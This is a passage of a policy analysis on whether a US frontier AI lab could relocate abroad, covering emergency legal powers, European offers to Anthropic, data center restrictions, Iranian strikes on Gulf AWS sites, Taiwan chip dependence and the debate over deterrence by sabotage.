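| He may confiscate property only in connection with armed hostilities or an attack, and only from foreigners | He could freeze the lab's money but not keep it |

Courts have rarely questioned a president's judgment that an emergency exists. Redwood Research thinks they would accept the loss of control over frontier AI as a foreign threat, and it points out that the government has already used the act to restrict American investment in chips abroad. Those restrictions concerned China, though, and a president who wanted to stop a move to Germany would probably have to claim that the technology could reach hostile countries from there.

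In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court interpreted the president's power over frozen property broadly. President Carter had frozen Iranian assets during the hostage crisis, and the Court let the government cancel American companies' court claims on those assets and return the money to Iran as part of the settlement.

The Supreme Court was much stricter in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), ruling six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs even though it lets the president "regulate" imports. Redwood Research considers this ruling irrelevant to a lab's departure because tariffs are taxes, whereas an order stopping the move would prohibit a transaction. Redwood is right about the holding, since the act expressly allows the president to block and prohibit transactions. But the case shows that the Court may read the act closely even when the president has declared an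 emergency.

In 2020 two federal judges blocked President Trump's attempt to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly because the act exempts information and users exchange information on the app. No court has decided whether weights count as information under the act. The Commerce Department could weaken a claim that the weights are exempt by putting them under export control first, because the exemption excludes some material that the government already controls. Congress could also avoid the exemption by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

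An American lab would also have constitutional protection. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets of an American charity in Oregon, and that it had given the charity too little notice. That decision applies in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, but it would probably only delay a freeze.

A judge might also hesitate to suspend the government's order while a case continued, because even a brief suspension could let Anthropic export its weights, and a later ruling for the government would not bring them back. The judge who suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic did not face this problem, since the government could reimpose those measures if it won.

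Blocking a company's move abroad would cost the government much less than nationalizing the company. The government would owe hundreds of billions of dollars if it took half of Anthropic, but courts have generally held that it owes nothing for property it only freezes. Redwood Research therefore expects a ban on leaving to come before nationalization, if either happens.

### Leaving in secret or leaving things behind

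Redwood Research considers a secret exit almost impossible. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about it, and banks, shipping companies and cloud providers would risk prosecution if they helped. Smugglers usually move chips in batches of a few thousand. At 3,000 H100-equivalents per batch, Anthropic would have needed about 400 shipments to move the chips it was using at the end of 2025.

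Smuggling on this scale is more plausible than it sounds, given how many chips smugglers have brought into China. But those chips arrived over several years and went to many buyers, each of whom could stay unnoticed. A frontier lab could not stay unnoticed or stop work for years while it waited for its chips.

A lab could secretly move its model weights abroad, since they take up only a few terabytes. If it serves European customers from European data centers, it may already have copies there, although on servers that American cloud companies control. Redwood Research argues that investigators would notice if a highly capable model appeared abroad without a long training run to explain it. Even if they did, the copy would already be out of their reach.

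The lab's other option is to abandon whatever it can't move. Redwood Research argues that this would cost a company its competitive position unless it was extremely far ahead. Suppose a third of its compute was abroad and it somehow kept that third. Even if it could buy chips freely and grow as fast as the world's total stock, returning to its former size would take between

$$7 \times \log_2 3 \approx 11 \quad \text{and} \quad 9 \times \log_2 3 \approx 14$$

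months, depending on which doubling time one uses. Either figure exceeds the American lead over China, and the labs that stayed in California would have kept growing in the meantime.

Even if the government froze none of its money, a lab under American sanctions would find it difficult to pay salaries and nearly impossible to raise as much money as Anthropic did in 2026. Nearly every large bank does business in the United States and would refuse to deal with the lab.

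Staff are the easiest part of a lab to move. Critics of the essay object that researchers can resign one at a time and join a foreign lab, so the company itself does not have to emigrate. Former researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French lab Mistral in 2023, and the American government did not try to stop them. California law also makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. The government can revoke an American's passport on national security grounds, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), but doing this to hundreds of engineers would be extraordinary.

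Researchers who emigrated would keep their tacit knowledge, but they would legally have to leave the lab's code and weights behind. Redwood Research doubts that what they remembered would be enough to compete with American labs. Mistral's experience supports this. It had excellent founders but is still not at the frontier, probably because it has much less money and compute. Emigrating researchers might be able to compete if several hundred of them left together for a country with a large supply of chips ready for them.

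### Would the government really stop a lab?

Redwood Research expects almost everyone in Washington to support blocking an AI company from leaving. The White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and both parties have supported limits on chip exports. News of a move would also humiliate the president, much as if the weapons maker Lockheed Martin announced it was moving to Canada.

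The Trump administration has allowed chip sales to China. If it is willing to strengthen a rival for the sake of Nvidia's profits, it might also let a lab move to an ally. Redwood Research responds that chip sales bring profits and jobs to American companies and spread reliance on American technology, while a lab's departure does neither. The government can also stop chip sales later more easily than it can make a company come back.

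Even during its dispute with Anthropic, the US administration would probably not have let another government control the company's newest models, because officials still wanted them. The administration had called Anthropic a danger to national security, though, and might have been glad to see it leave.

Allied countries might resist. A German government that had attracted a frontier lab would not want to give it up, and Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the precedents favor the United States. After the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union forbade European companies to comply with many of them, but most large companies left Iran anyway because they needed the American market more. Redwood Research expects milder measures against a lab in an allied country, such as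 prosecuting its leaders and denying it American cloud services, but these would still be enough to cripple it.

A weak president could still act. Congress can end a declared emergency only with his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so Trump kept these powers after losing the midterm elections. He still needs officials, banks and cloud companies to follow his orders. Redwood Research's argument is strong for a functioning government, but it gives little reason to think that a government could keep a lab in the country if these groups stopped obeying it.

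### Europe's invitations to Anthropic

European politicians have twice proposed bringing Anthropic to Europe. After the Pentagon dispute, Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesman for Germany's Social Democrats, wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. According to DW, he suggested Berlin, Paris or Munich as a new base and proposed an alliance of investors, including European pension funds. He thought Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms suited European law, which puts more weight on protecting the individual.

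The second invitation followed the June order on foreign nationals. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, wrote to the European Commission asking it to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union," as Aaj News' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports. He offered legal certainty and access to the European market. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that Pröll expected people to doubt the proposal could work. The Austrian government released the letter on June 28, and Commerce lifted its order two days later.

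Neither letter came from someone who could commit the money or the chips. The EU has much less data center capacity than the United States, and much of that capacity was already serving other customers. European pension funds could help finance a lab, but the US government can review and block investments that give foreigners control of an American business.

The Commission was much more restrained. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews only that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners." Others wanted Europe to build its own capacity. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed sharing compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, according to Fortune (2026), and The Decoder argued that real sovereignty requires European infrastructure. Building capacity seems more realistic, since an Anthropic office in Vienna that used chips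 in Virginia would have been just as subject to the June order.

Anthropic has shown no public interest in leaving the United States. According to IAPP, its representative told a European Parliament hearing that the company would continue to cooperate with the US government on a predictable framework for customers and governments. Some members were annoyed that he had come instead of the head of public policy, whom they had asked to testify. The Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak concluded that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe."

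### Offices in London and Singapore

American labs are expanding abroad, but mainly to hire people and win customers. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that Anthropic has taken offices in London for 800 people, about four times its staff there at the time. OpenAI has opened its first permanent British office. AI companies leased 565,000 square feet in London in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 and 130,000 in 2024. A property developer attributed the demand to London's talent.

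OpenAI has also put about $235 million into an applied AI lab in Singapore, its first outside the United States, with roughly 200 jobs. Anthropic opened an office there in October and signed an agreement with the government on testing AI systems, but gave no headcount or budget, according to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026).

These offices would make it somewhat easier for a lab to keep its staff in a crisis. An engineer who lost an American visa could transfer to London and go on working with the same team. The London office is big enough for this to matter. But its staff would still work for an American company and use mostly American chips, and an order from the US government could cut off their access to those chips.

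### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned stock market listing on October 26, 2026. In a prospectus, companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there doesn't mean the company expects the event. The document is more useful for its figures and for what Anthropic says it is doing about a risk.

Anthropic warns that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). These could include investigations, selective enforcement and visa decisions that affect its employees, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*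 reports that the company also told investors that restrictions like the June order could return. Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so its main worry must be what the government can do to its other business.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalization among the political risks in the company's prospectus. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) suggests that the company may have left out a more specific danger, which is that the government could seize control of it for much less than the $1.4 trillion at which it hoped to list.

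An American lab that moved abroad would leave much of its business behind. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, and 47 percent of all its sales went through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Both companies are also large investors in Anthropic and supply much of its compute. If they had to stop working with Anthropic, it would lose sales, funding and chips at once.

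Anthropic has also committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars of compute. Reuters counted more than $417 billion in long-term commitments by early 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a higher figure from the October filing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) both put the total at roughly $800 billion.

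Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. Mowshowitz reports that the company has $131 billion on hand, which would cover only 15 months of those payments. It needs its American revenue to pay the rest, and if it left, suppliers could sue for what it owed.

Most of Anthropic's data centers are in the United States, which exposes the company to changes in regulation, construction bans and power failures there. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that Anthropic is expanding its network abroad to reduce these risks and depend less on the United States. This is the clearest evidence that a frontier lab sees its concentration in one country as a problem. But the $50 billion data center plan Anthropic announced in 2025 is for Texas and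 New York.

### Data centers after the November elections

Local opposition now pushes more data center construction abroad than political fear does. Neighbors object to the noise and to the demand for electricity and water. SMARTmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu* reports that New York has stopped issuing state permits for large new facilities and that Texas can disconnect big electricity users in an emergency. Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* reports that Oracle invoked force majeure, a contract clause for events outside a company's control, because opposition and regulatory setbacks had made it so hard to secure power for a New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI.

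On November 3, 2026, voters favored restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia cited in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The results included five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Other measures only changed zoning or required approval. Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires developers to get approval for any project that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

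The elections for higher office may matter more. Democrats who campaigned partly on restricting data centers won important races in Georgia and in Texas, where Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott. One research firm expects Texas to get about a quarter of the new American data center capacity due by 2030. Anthropic has signed contracts for at least $44 billion of capacity there, in addition to its plan for Texas and New York.

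Estimates of the effect on construction are much less solid than the election results. Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora* cites a Goldman Sachs analysis in which moratoriums could delay up to 45 percent of planned US data centers. That figure is an upper limit, and it covers delayed projects rather than projects moved abroad.

Sunnucks also quotes a second estimate, which the technology consultant Stanislav Kazanov attributes to the data company Modo Energy. Modo Energy tracks 633 gigawatts of planned AI data centers in the US, and Kazanov says 26 percent of that capacity is in states where the new governor plans an immediate halt. That is about 165 gigawatts, more than three times the capacity of all US data centers at the end of 2025. Developers can't be planning to build anything close to that soon, so the list must include many speculative projects, and halting 26 percent of the planned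 capacity would reduce actual construction by an unknown amount. The new governors have also not taken office yet.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data center investment in Malaysia the day after the elections, Sunnucks reports. Planning such a project takes more than a day, so the vote can't have caused it. The sum is also small by the industry's standards. Five American technology companies, including Alphabet, together spent that much on capital investment every six days in the third quarter.

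Most of the experts whom Sunnucks quotes expect some capacity will move abroad, but several work for companies in the regions they recommend. Arnold Platz, the head of a Hungarian firm, praises Hungary's power and fast permits, and a consultant in Thailand expects Thailand to gain. Even so, Platz describes the trend as "diversification, not an exodus." Kazanov expects developers to first try friendlier American states, federal land and sites with their own power plants.

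Anthropic could, in principle, do most of its computing abroad while its researchers stayed in San Francisco. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of the company's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and distance from users doesn't affect training. Thomas Anglero, who runs a Norwegian AI company, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic need data centers near American users because distance slows their answers. The delay matters little for a chatbot, though, since a signal crosses the Atlantic and back in about a tenth of a second and an answer often takes several seconds.

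The American share of new AI compute was still rising in the first half of 2026, before the November votes. A shift of construction to other countries would take a year or more to show up in that share.

### A company that leaves and a data center built elsewhere

If Anthropic trains a model in Malaysia in 2028, the best model would still come from an American lab. Anthropic's researchers, managers, investors and most of its customers could still be American, and it would need the US government's permission to bring the chips to Malaysia. The training location alone would therefore not show that frontier AI was leaving the United States.

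A lab that moved abroad would answer mainly to its new country. No frontier lab has done this, and the evidence suggests that none is preparing to. The office leases, the Singapore agreement and the data center plans all fit a company growing in many countries while keeping its headquarters in California. Anthropic would be unlikely to sell shares to American investors and sign long contracts in Texas if it intended to leave soon.

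More data centers abroad would still make it easier for a lab to leave later. A lab with half its compute in Europe would lose far less by leaving than one with nearly all of it in the United States, as long as the European owners kept serving it. The US government can discourage building abroad by licensing fewer chips for export, and Congress may require it to. Local bans on data centers have the opposite effect, because a lab that can't get enough power in Texas has a reason to build in Norway even if it trusts the president.

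## Attacks on data centers and chip factories

Some data centers that American companies have built abroad are within range of a hostile army. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The next day, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

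### Fire, water and power cuts

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three "availability zones." Each zone has its own power, cooling and network connections, so the others can take over if one fails. But according to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the zones in a region are all within 100 kilometers of each other, so an attacker who can reach one can usually reach the rest.

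The first UAE data center caught fire after something struck it at about 4:30 in the afternoon, according to AWS updates in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. The fire department then cut the power, including the backup generators, which shut down servers the drone had not hit. Five hours after the strike, AWS still reported that the region's other zones were working normally. But customers also lost service in a second zone, as 404 Media's *amazon data centers on fire after iranian missile strikes on dubai* reports, and the region could not run properly on the remaining one.

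Water from the fire suppression systems did further damage. JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes* cites Business Insider's account of an internal Amazon document. According to the document, the water at one site was three to four centimeters deep, and 14 racks of cloud servers and five other racks were offline. A large data center has hundreds or thousands of racks, so if the count is right, the lack of power, cooling and safe access must have caused much more of the early outage than smashed servers did.

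An attacker may be able to shut down a data center without hitting its servers. Data centers depend on cooling units and generators that often stand in the open. Losing some of the chillers can take a whole site offline, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payment firms, the data company Snowflake and three of the largest Emirati banks reported disruptions. AWS customers elsewhere noticed little disruption.

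### Repairs that took longer than anyone expected

Two days after the strikes, AWS reported progress on repairs in the UAE, but Iran then attacked again. AWS lost service in Bahrain twice in March and lost a second zone there in April. *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that by early April Amazon was telling its staff to give both regions low priority. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*, Amazon told customers later that spring that the UAE repairs would take several months.

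Even that was too optimistic, because in September AWS announced that it could not restore access to anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026). The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* adds that most customers in Bahrain had already moved their work elsewhere on the company's advice. AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE but has not published a date for finishing, and it plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Part of the delay must come from the war, because it makes little sense to install new servers where drones may hit them again.

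No lab is known to have trained a frontier model at these sites, so the strikes are weak evidence about how an attack would affect a training run. They do show why a lab should keep copies of its data elsewhere, because AWS could offer its customers other servers but could not recover data stored only at the damaged sites. Experimental results and training data take up more space than model weights, and a lab that kept them in a single region could lose years of work.

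### What Iran claimed

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that took responsibility for the attacks, claimed more than anyone else has confirmed:

| Iranian claim | What others confirmed |
|---|---|
| It struck the Bahrain site in March on purpose, to learn what part such sites play in enemy military work | AWS confirmed damage from a nearby strike and declined to comment on the motive |
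| It "destroyed" Amazon's cloud center in Bahrain in early April | AWS confirmed that a second zone failed in April and later gave up on recovering the data, but never described a building as destroyed |
| It hit an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2 | Dubai first denied this, then reported that debris from an intercepted weapon had fallen on the front of Oracle's building |

The two April claims come from The Star's *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny* (2026), and Dubai's correction comes from w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*.

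Iran very probably aimed at the UAE data centers. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that Iranian drones had been hitting other Gulf targets with some precision, and that an Iranian news agency then listed American technology companies as legitimate targets. RUSI thinks Iran wanted to raise the cost of the war for the Gulf states and American investors, and to disrupt daily life.

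Iran probably did not know whether the buildings held military data. The American military uses AWS, including to run Claude for some intelligence work, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any of that use. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that the more sensitive government data stays in facilities inside the United States.

Military customers also affect whether an attack is legal. Under the laws of war, a data center that serves only civilians may not be attacked, but one that also serves an army can be a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. Cloud companies don't publish which customers use which building, so an attacker can hardly make that judgment honestly. As the labs take on more defense work, hostile governments will find it easier to argue that the data centers running the labs' models are lawful targets.

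### Gulf AI projects since the strikes

Before the war, the Gulf was one of the few places outside the United States and China where developers planned gigawatt-scale AI data centers. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports no broad construction stoppages across more than $100 billion of major projects, although insurance costs have risen sharply and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has caused some delays.

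The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus near Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42, with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. At full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, and G42's data center division expects the first 200 megawatts before the end of 2026. In April the Iranian military threatened the site in a video that showed its location on a map. The campus is next to an air base that hosts American troops.

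The UAE government is now likely to spread the later phases across the country. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people, describes plans for blast-resistant concrete, drone interceptors and underground halls, with the most sensitive data stored inside mountains. The plan isn't final, and G42 says work is progressing as planned. Several smaller sites are harder to destroy than one large one, but each needs its own power lines, cooling and air defenses. Winter-Levy told EnterpriseAM that such protection is expensive, which weakens the case for building in the Gulf, since cheap power was one of the region's main attractions.

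American companies are sending mixed signals about investing in the Gulf. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. In July, the Trump administration let G42 and American companies in the UAE obtain advanced AI chips without export licenses. But Tahir Gok, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM, says several international developers have told him their boards have become more cautious about further projects. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its part of the campus by mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that the company signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services in early November, so it has evidently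 not given up on the country.

Iran has also continued to put pressure on AI companies. In October the speaker of its parliament warned governments and funds in the region against giving money, land or energy to any that help Iran's enemies.

The war has made the Gulf much less suitable for a lab that wants to leave the United States. Abu Dhabi has money, electricity and chips, but it relies heavily on American weapons and troops for its air defense. A lab that moved there to escape the US government would depend on that government to protect its data centers.

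### Why chips depend on Taiwan

Iran's drones put existing computers out of service. A war over Taiwan would stop most of the world's supply of new ones.

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips but do not manufacture them. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers using machines from ASML, and each wafer takes roughly three months to go through the factory. TSMC then mounts the finished processor next to stacks of fast memory, most of which comes from South Korea. Without this second stage, called advanced packaging, the processor is useless for training large models. TSMC does most of its wafer production and most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan.

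An invasion would probably stop production even if no bomb hit a factory. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader could not run the factories, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely. China would therefore be unlikely to gain a working supply of chips by force, but it could cut off the supply to everyone else.

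A blockade could have nearly the same effect more slowly. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy, and liquefied gas is hard to store. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, simulated a Chinese blockade in 26 war games for *Lights Out?* (2025) and found that natural gas would run out in about ten days. The Taiwanese government could give TSMC the remaining power, but only by taking it from homes and hospitals. If China only inspected ships and let fuel through, production might continue, because finished chips leave by air.

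### How much Arizona could replace

TSMC began mass production at its first factory in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia presented the first wafer of its Blackwell AI chips made there. The factory is larger than one might think. TSMC planned it for 20,000 wafers a month, and a wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. If it made nothing else, it could print

$$20{,}000 \times 12 \times 60 \approx 14\ \text{million}$$

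such chips a year, before subtracting defective ones. The whole world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Several things prevent Arizona from replacing Taiwan, though. The factory also makes chips for Apple and AMD. Nvidia's newest AI chips, the Rubin generation, need a more advanced process, which TSMC does not plan to offer in Arizona until the second half of 2027. Packaging is the biggest constraint. TSMC has been sending wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for this step, and the large packaging plant that the American company Amkor is building nearby should start production only in 2028. Amkor and Intel already package chips in other countries, but they have much less capacity of the right kind, and a chip designed for TSMC's method can't simply switch to theirs.

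Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips. A chip designer would have to adapt its product to their processes and test it again, which usually takes more than a year. Samsung's main factories are in South Korea, close enough to Taiwan that a war might disrupt them too.

If Taiwan's factories stopped at the end of 2026, the rest of the world could probably fabricate a substantial number of slightly older AI chips but package only a small fraction of them. The outlook improves from 2028, when the first large American packaging lines are due.

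Published estimates mostly concern the whole economy:

| Estimate | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | Permanent loss of Taiwan's contract chip factories | At least three years and $350 billion to replace them |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | More than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output |
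| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | About 5% of world output |

None of these measures the effect on AI, and all date from before the recent surge in spending on data centers. The three-year estimate covers every kind of chip made in Taiwan, including cheap ones for cars. AI companies pay more than almost any other customer, so they would probably get the first replacement capacity. They would still have to wait for machines from ASML, which can't build them much faster in an emergency.

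### Losing chips and losing new supply

Suppose world compute grows by a factor $g$ each year and an attack destroys a share $s$ of it. If the remaining stock then grows at the same rate as before, it returns to its old size after $t$ years, where

$$(1-s)\,g^t = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{\ln\!\big(1/(1-s)\big)}{\ln g}.$$

Sales since 2024 imply that $g$ is about 2.5. For a loss of 1 percent,

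$$t = \frac{\ln(1/0.99)}{\ln 2.5} \approx 0.011\ \text{years},$$

or four days. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power at the end of 2025, 1 percent of the world's compute would have used about 190 megawatts, close to the capacity of the first stage of Stargate UAE. If Iran had destroyed a full site of that size then, it would have delayed the world's total by less than a week.

The formula is pessimistic for large losses. It implies that a world with half as many chips would also add half as many the next year, which might happen if AI companies had lost the income to pay for more. If the factories kept to their original schedule and somebody bought everything they made, the recovery would be faster:

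| Share destroyed | Remaining stock grows 2.5-fold a year | Factories keep to their old schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 42 days | 38 days |
| 50% | 9 months | 5 months |
| 72% (the American share) | 17 months | 7 months |

The two methods agree when the loss is small, so an attack on a few data centers is a minor problem for the world, even if it is serious for their owners.

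A halt in chip production is different because it lowers $g$ itself. In a normal year, a stock of 100 chips grows to 250, which takes 150 new ones. Suppose Taiwan was going to supply 90 percent of these and stops. The world then gets only 15 new chips, and $g$ falls from 2.5 to 1.15. After a year, the world has 115 chips instead of 250 and is behind by

$$\frac{\ln(250/115)}{\ln 2.5} \approx 0.85\ \text{years}.$$

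A one-year halt therefore causes a delay of about ten months, even if no computers are destroyed. Under the same formula, an attacker bombing data centers would have to destroy 54 percent of the world's AI chips to cause the same delay. If the halt lasted the three years that BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association thought it would take to replace Taiwan's chip factories, the delay would grow to about two and a half years.

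A halt in production also makes every other loss of compute harder to recover from. With $g$ at 1.15, it takes 26 days to make up for losing 1 percent of the world's compute. If production stopped completely, $g$ would be 1 and the loss would be permanent.

The 90 percent figure is an assumption, and compute is only one source of progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. Researchers could keep finding such methods with the chips they had, and labs could move chips from serving customers to research. But this research also requires experiments, which need compute, so a halt would probably slow frontier progress considerably without stopping it.

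The United States would probably keep its lead during such a halt, because it already has most of the chips. China has about 10 percent of the world's AI compute and could keep making its own chips, but Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. In the example above, Nvidia makes at most 150 chips in a normal year, so Huawei makes fewer than six. China would go from 10 chips to at most 16 in the first year, while the United States would still have 72. China would also lose its supply of the American-designed chips it buys, rents or smuggles, since TSMC makes those too. It could eventually catch up if its factories grew quickly while everyone else waited, but this would take several years.

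### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the vulnerability of data centers could make the world safer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

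According to the argument, a state that builds and controls superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, could dominate its rivals, and everyone may suffer if it loses control. A rival would therefore have good reason to stop the project. It could spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. Because each state knows that the others can do this, none gains by racing ahead.

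Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already close to this situation and want to make it more stable. They recommend that states build data centers away from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people, and make clear in advance how they would respond to each provocation. Inspections could reassure rivals that a project isn't the kind they fear.

The Gulf strikes support the claim that AI data centers are easy targets. While under heavy bombardment, Iran used cheap drones to put parts of Amazon's network out of service for more than half a year. The United States is much farther from Iran, but distance no longer guarantees safety. In June 2025, Ukraine damaged bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with small drones it had smuggled in on trucks.

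Sabotage may delay a project too briefly to deter anyone, though. OpenAI's power use more than tripled in 2025. If a rival destroyed a fifth of its compute and OpenAI then grew at the same rate, it would be back to its old size in

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln(1.9/0.6)} \approx 0.19\ \text{years},$$

or about ten weeks. To hold OpenAI back by a full year, the attacker would have to destroy more than two-thirds of its chips, which are spread over many sites. That would look like the opening of a war, and the United States would be likely to treat it as one. Secret sabotage is less dangerous, but the victim can usually repair the damage and improve its defenses.

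In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a state can see missiles coming and be confident that its own will work. A state that relies on sabotage must notice a dangerous project early enough, be sure what it is, and trust that its attack will succeed. Jason Ross Arnold similarly objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that satellite images can show buildings and power lines but not a better training method, so a state might miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised American observers with a model trained with relatively little compute.

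David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), broadly accepts the original proposal but thinks states would need to act earlier than it suggests. If they wait until AI systems are improving themselves without human help, they may have only weeks to react. An earlier limit would be safer but would also cover work American labs already do, since they use their own models for much of their programming.

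Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without exact limits, as it did during the Cold War, when neither side knew precisely what would start a nuclear war. But uncertainty can make states more careful only if they believe the other side would attack, and neither China nor the United States has publicly threatened to bomb the other's data centers over AI.

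MAIM also works only if data centers stay vulnerable, but their owners want to protect them. The UAE is considering putting data centers in mountains and bunkers after losing only ordinary cloud servers. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons program. A government that lost an AI data center to sabotage might likewise rebuild at hidden sites, where rivals would find its work harder to monitor.

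Gulf sites would be the easiest American-run targets, because an attack on them would kill few Americans and wouldn't touch American territory. But they hold a small part of the labs' compute. Attacking Taiwan's chip factories would be far more effective, since a long halt there would delay AI worldwide by years. A state that was losing the AI race badly might therefore threaten them, although a halt would also deprive China of most of its imported chips and a large part of its trade.

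Threats of sabotage work only against a government that can restrain its labs. If the American government lost control over its labs, China could no longer restrain them by threatening Washington. It would have to threaten the companies directly, attack their data centers or accept whatever they built.

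## A breakdown of government in the United States

If the US government lost control of American AI labs, China could not restrain the labs by threatening the government, and the government could not protect them. No country has lost its government while building frontier AI, so the evidence for this case comes from surveys, government breakdowns in other countries and arithmetic.

### Decline, crisis and collapse

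There is plenty of evidence of political decline in the United States but none so far of collapse, though people often say "collapse" when they mean decline. In a decline, the government still works, but its courts are weaker, its officials less honest or its elections less fair. In a constitutional crisis, officials disagree about who lawfully holds power and have no accepted way to settle the question. In a collapse, the government can no longer govern.

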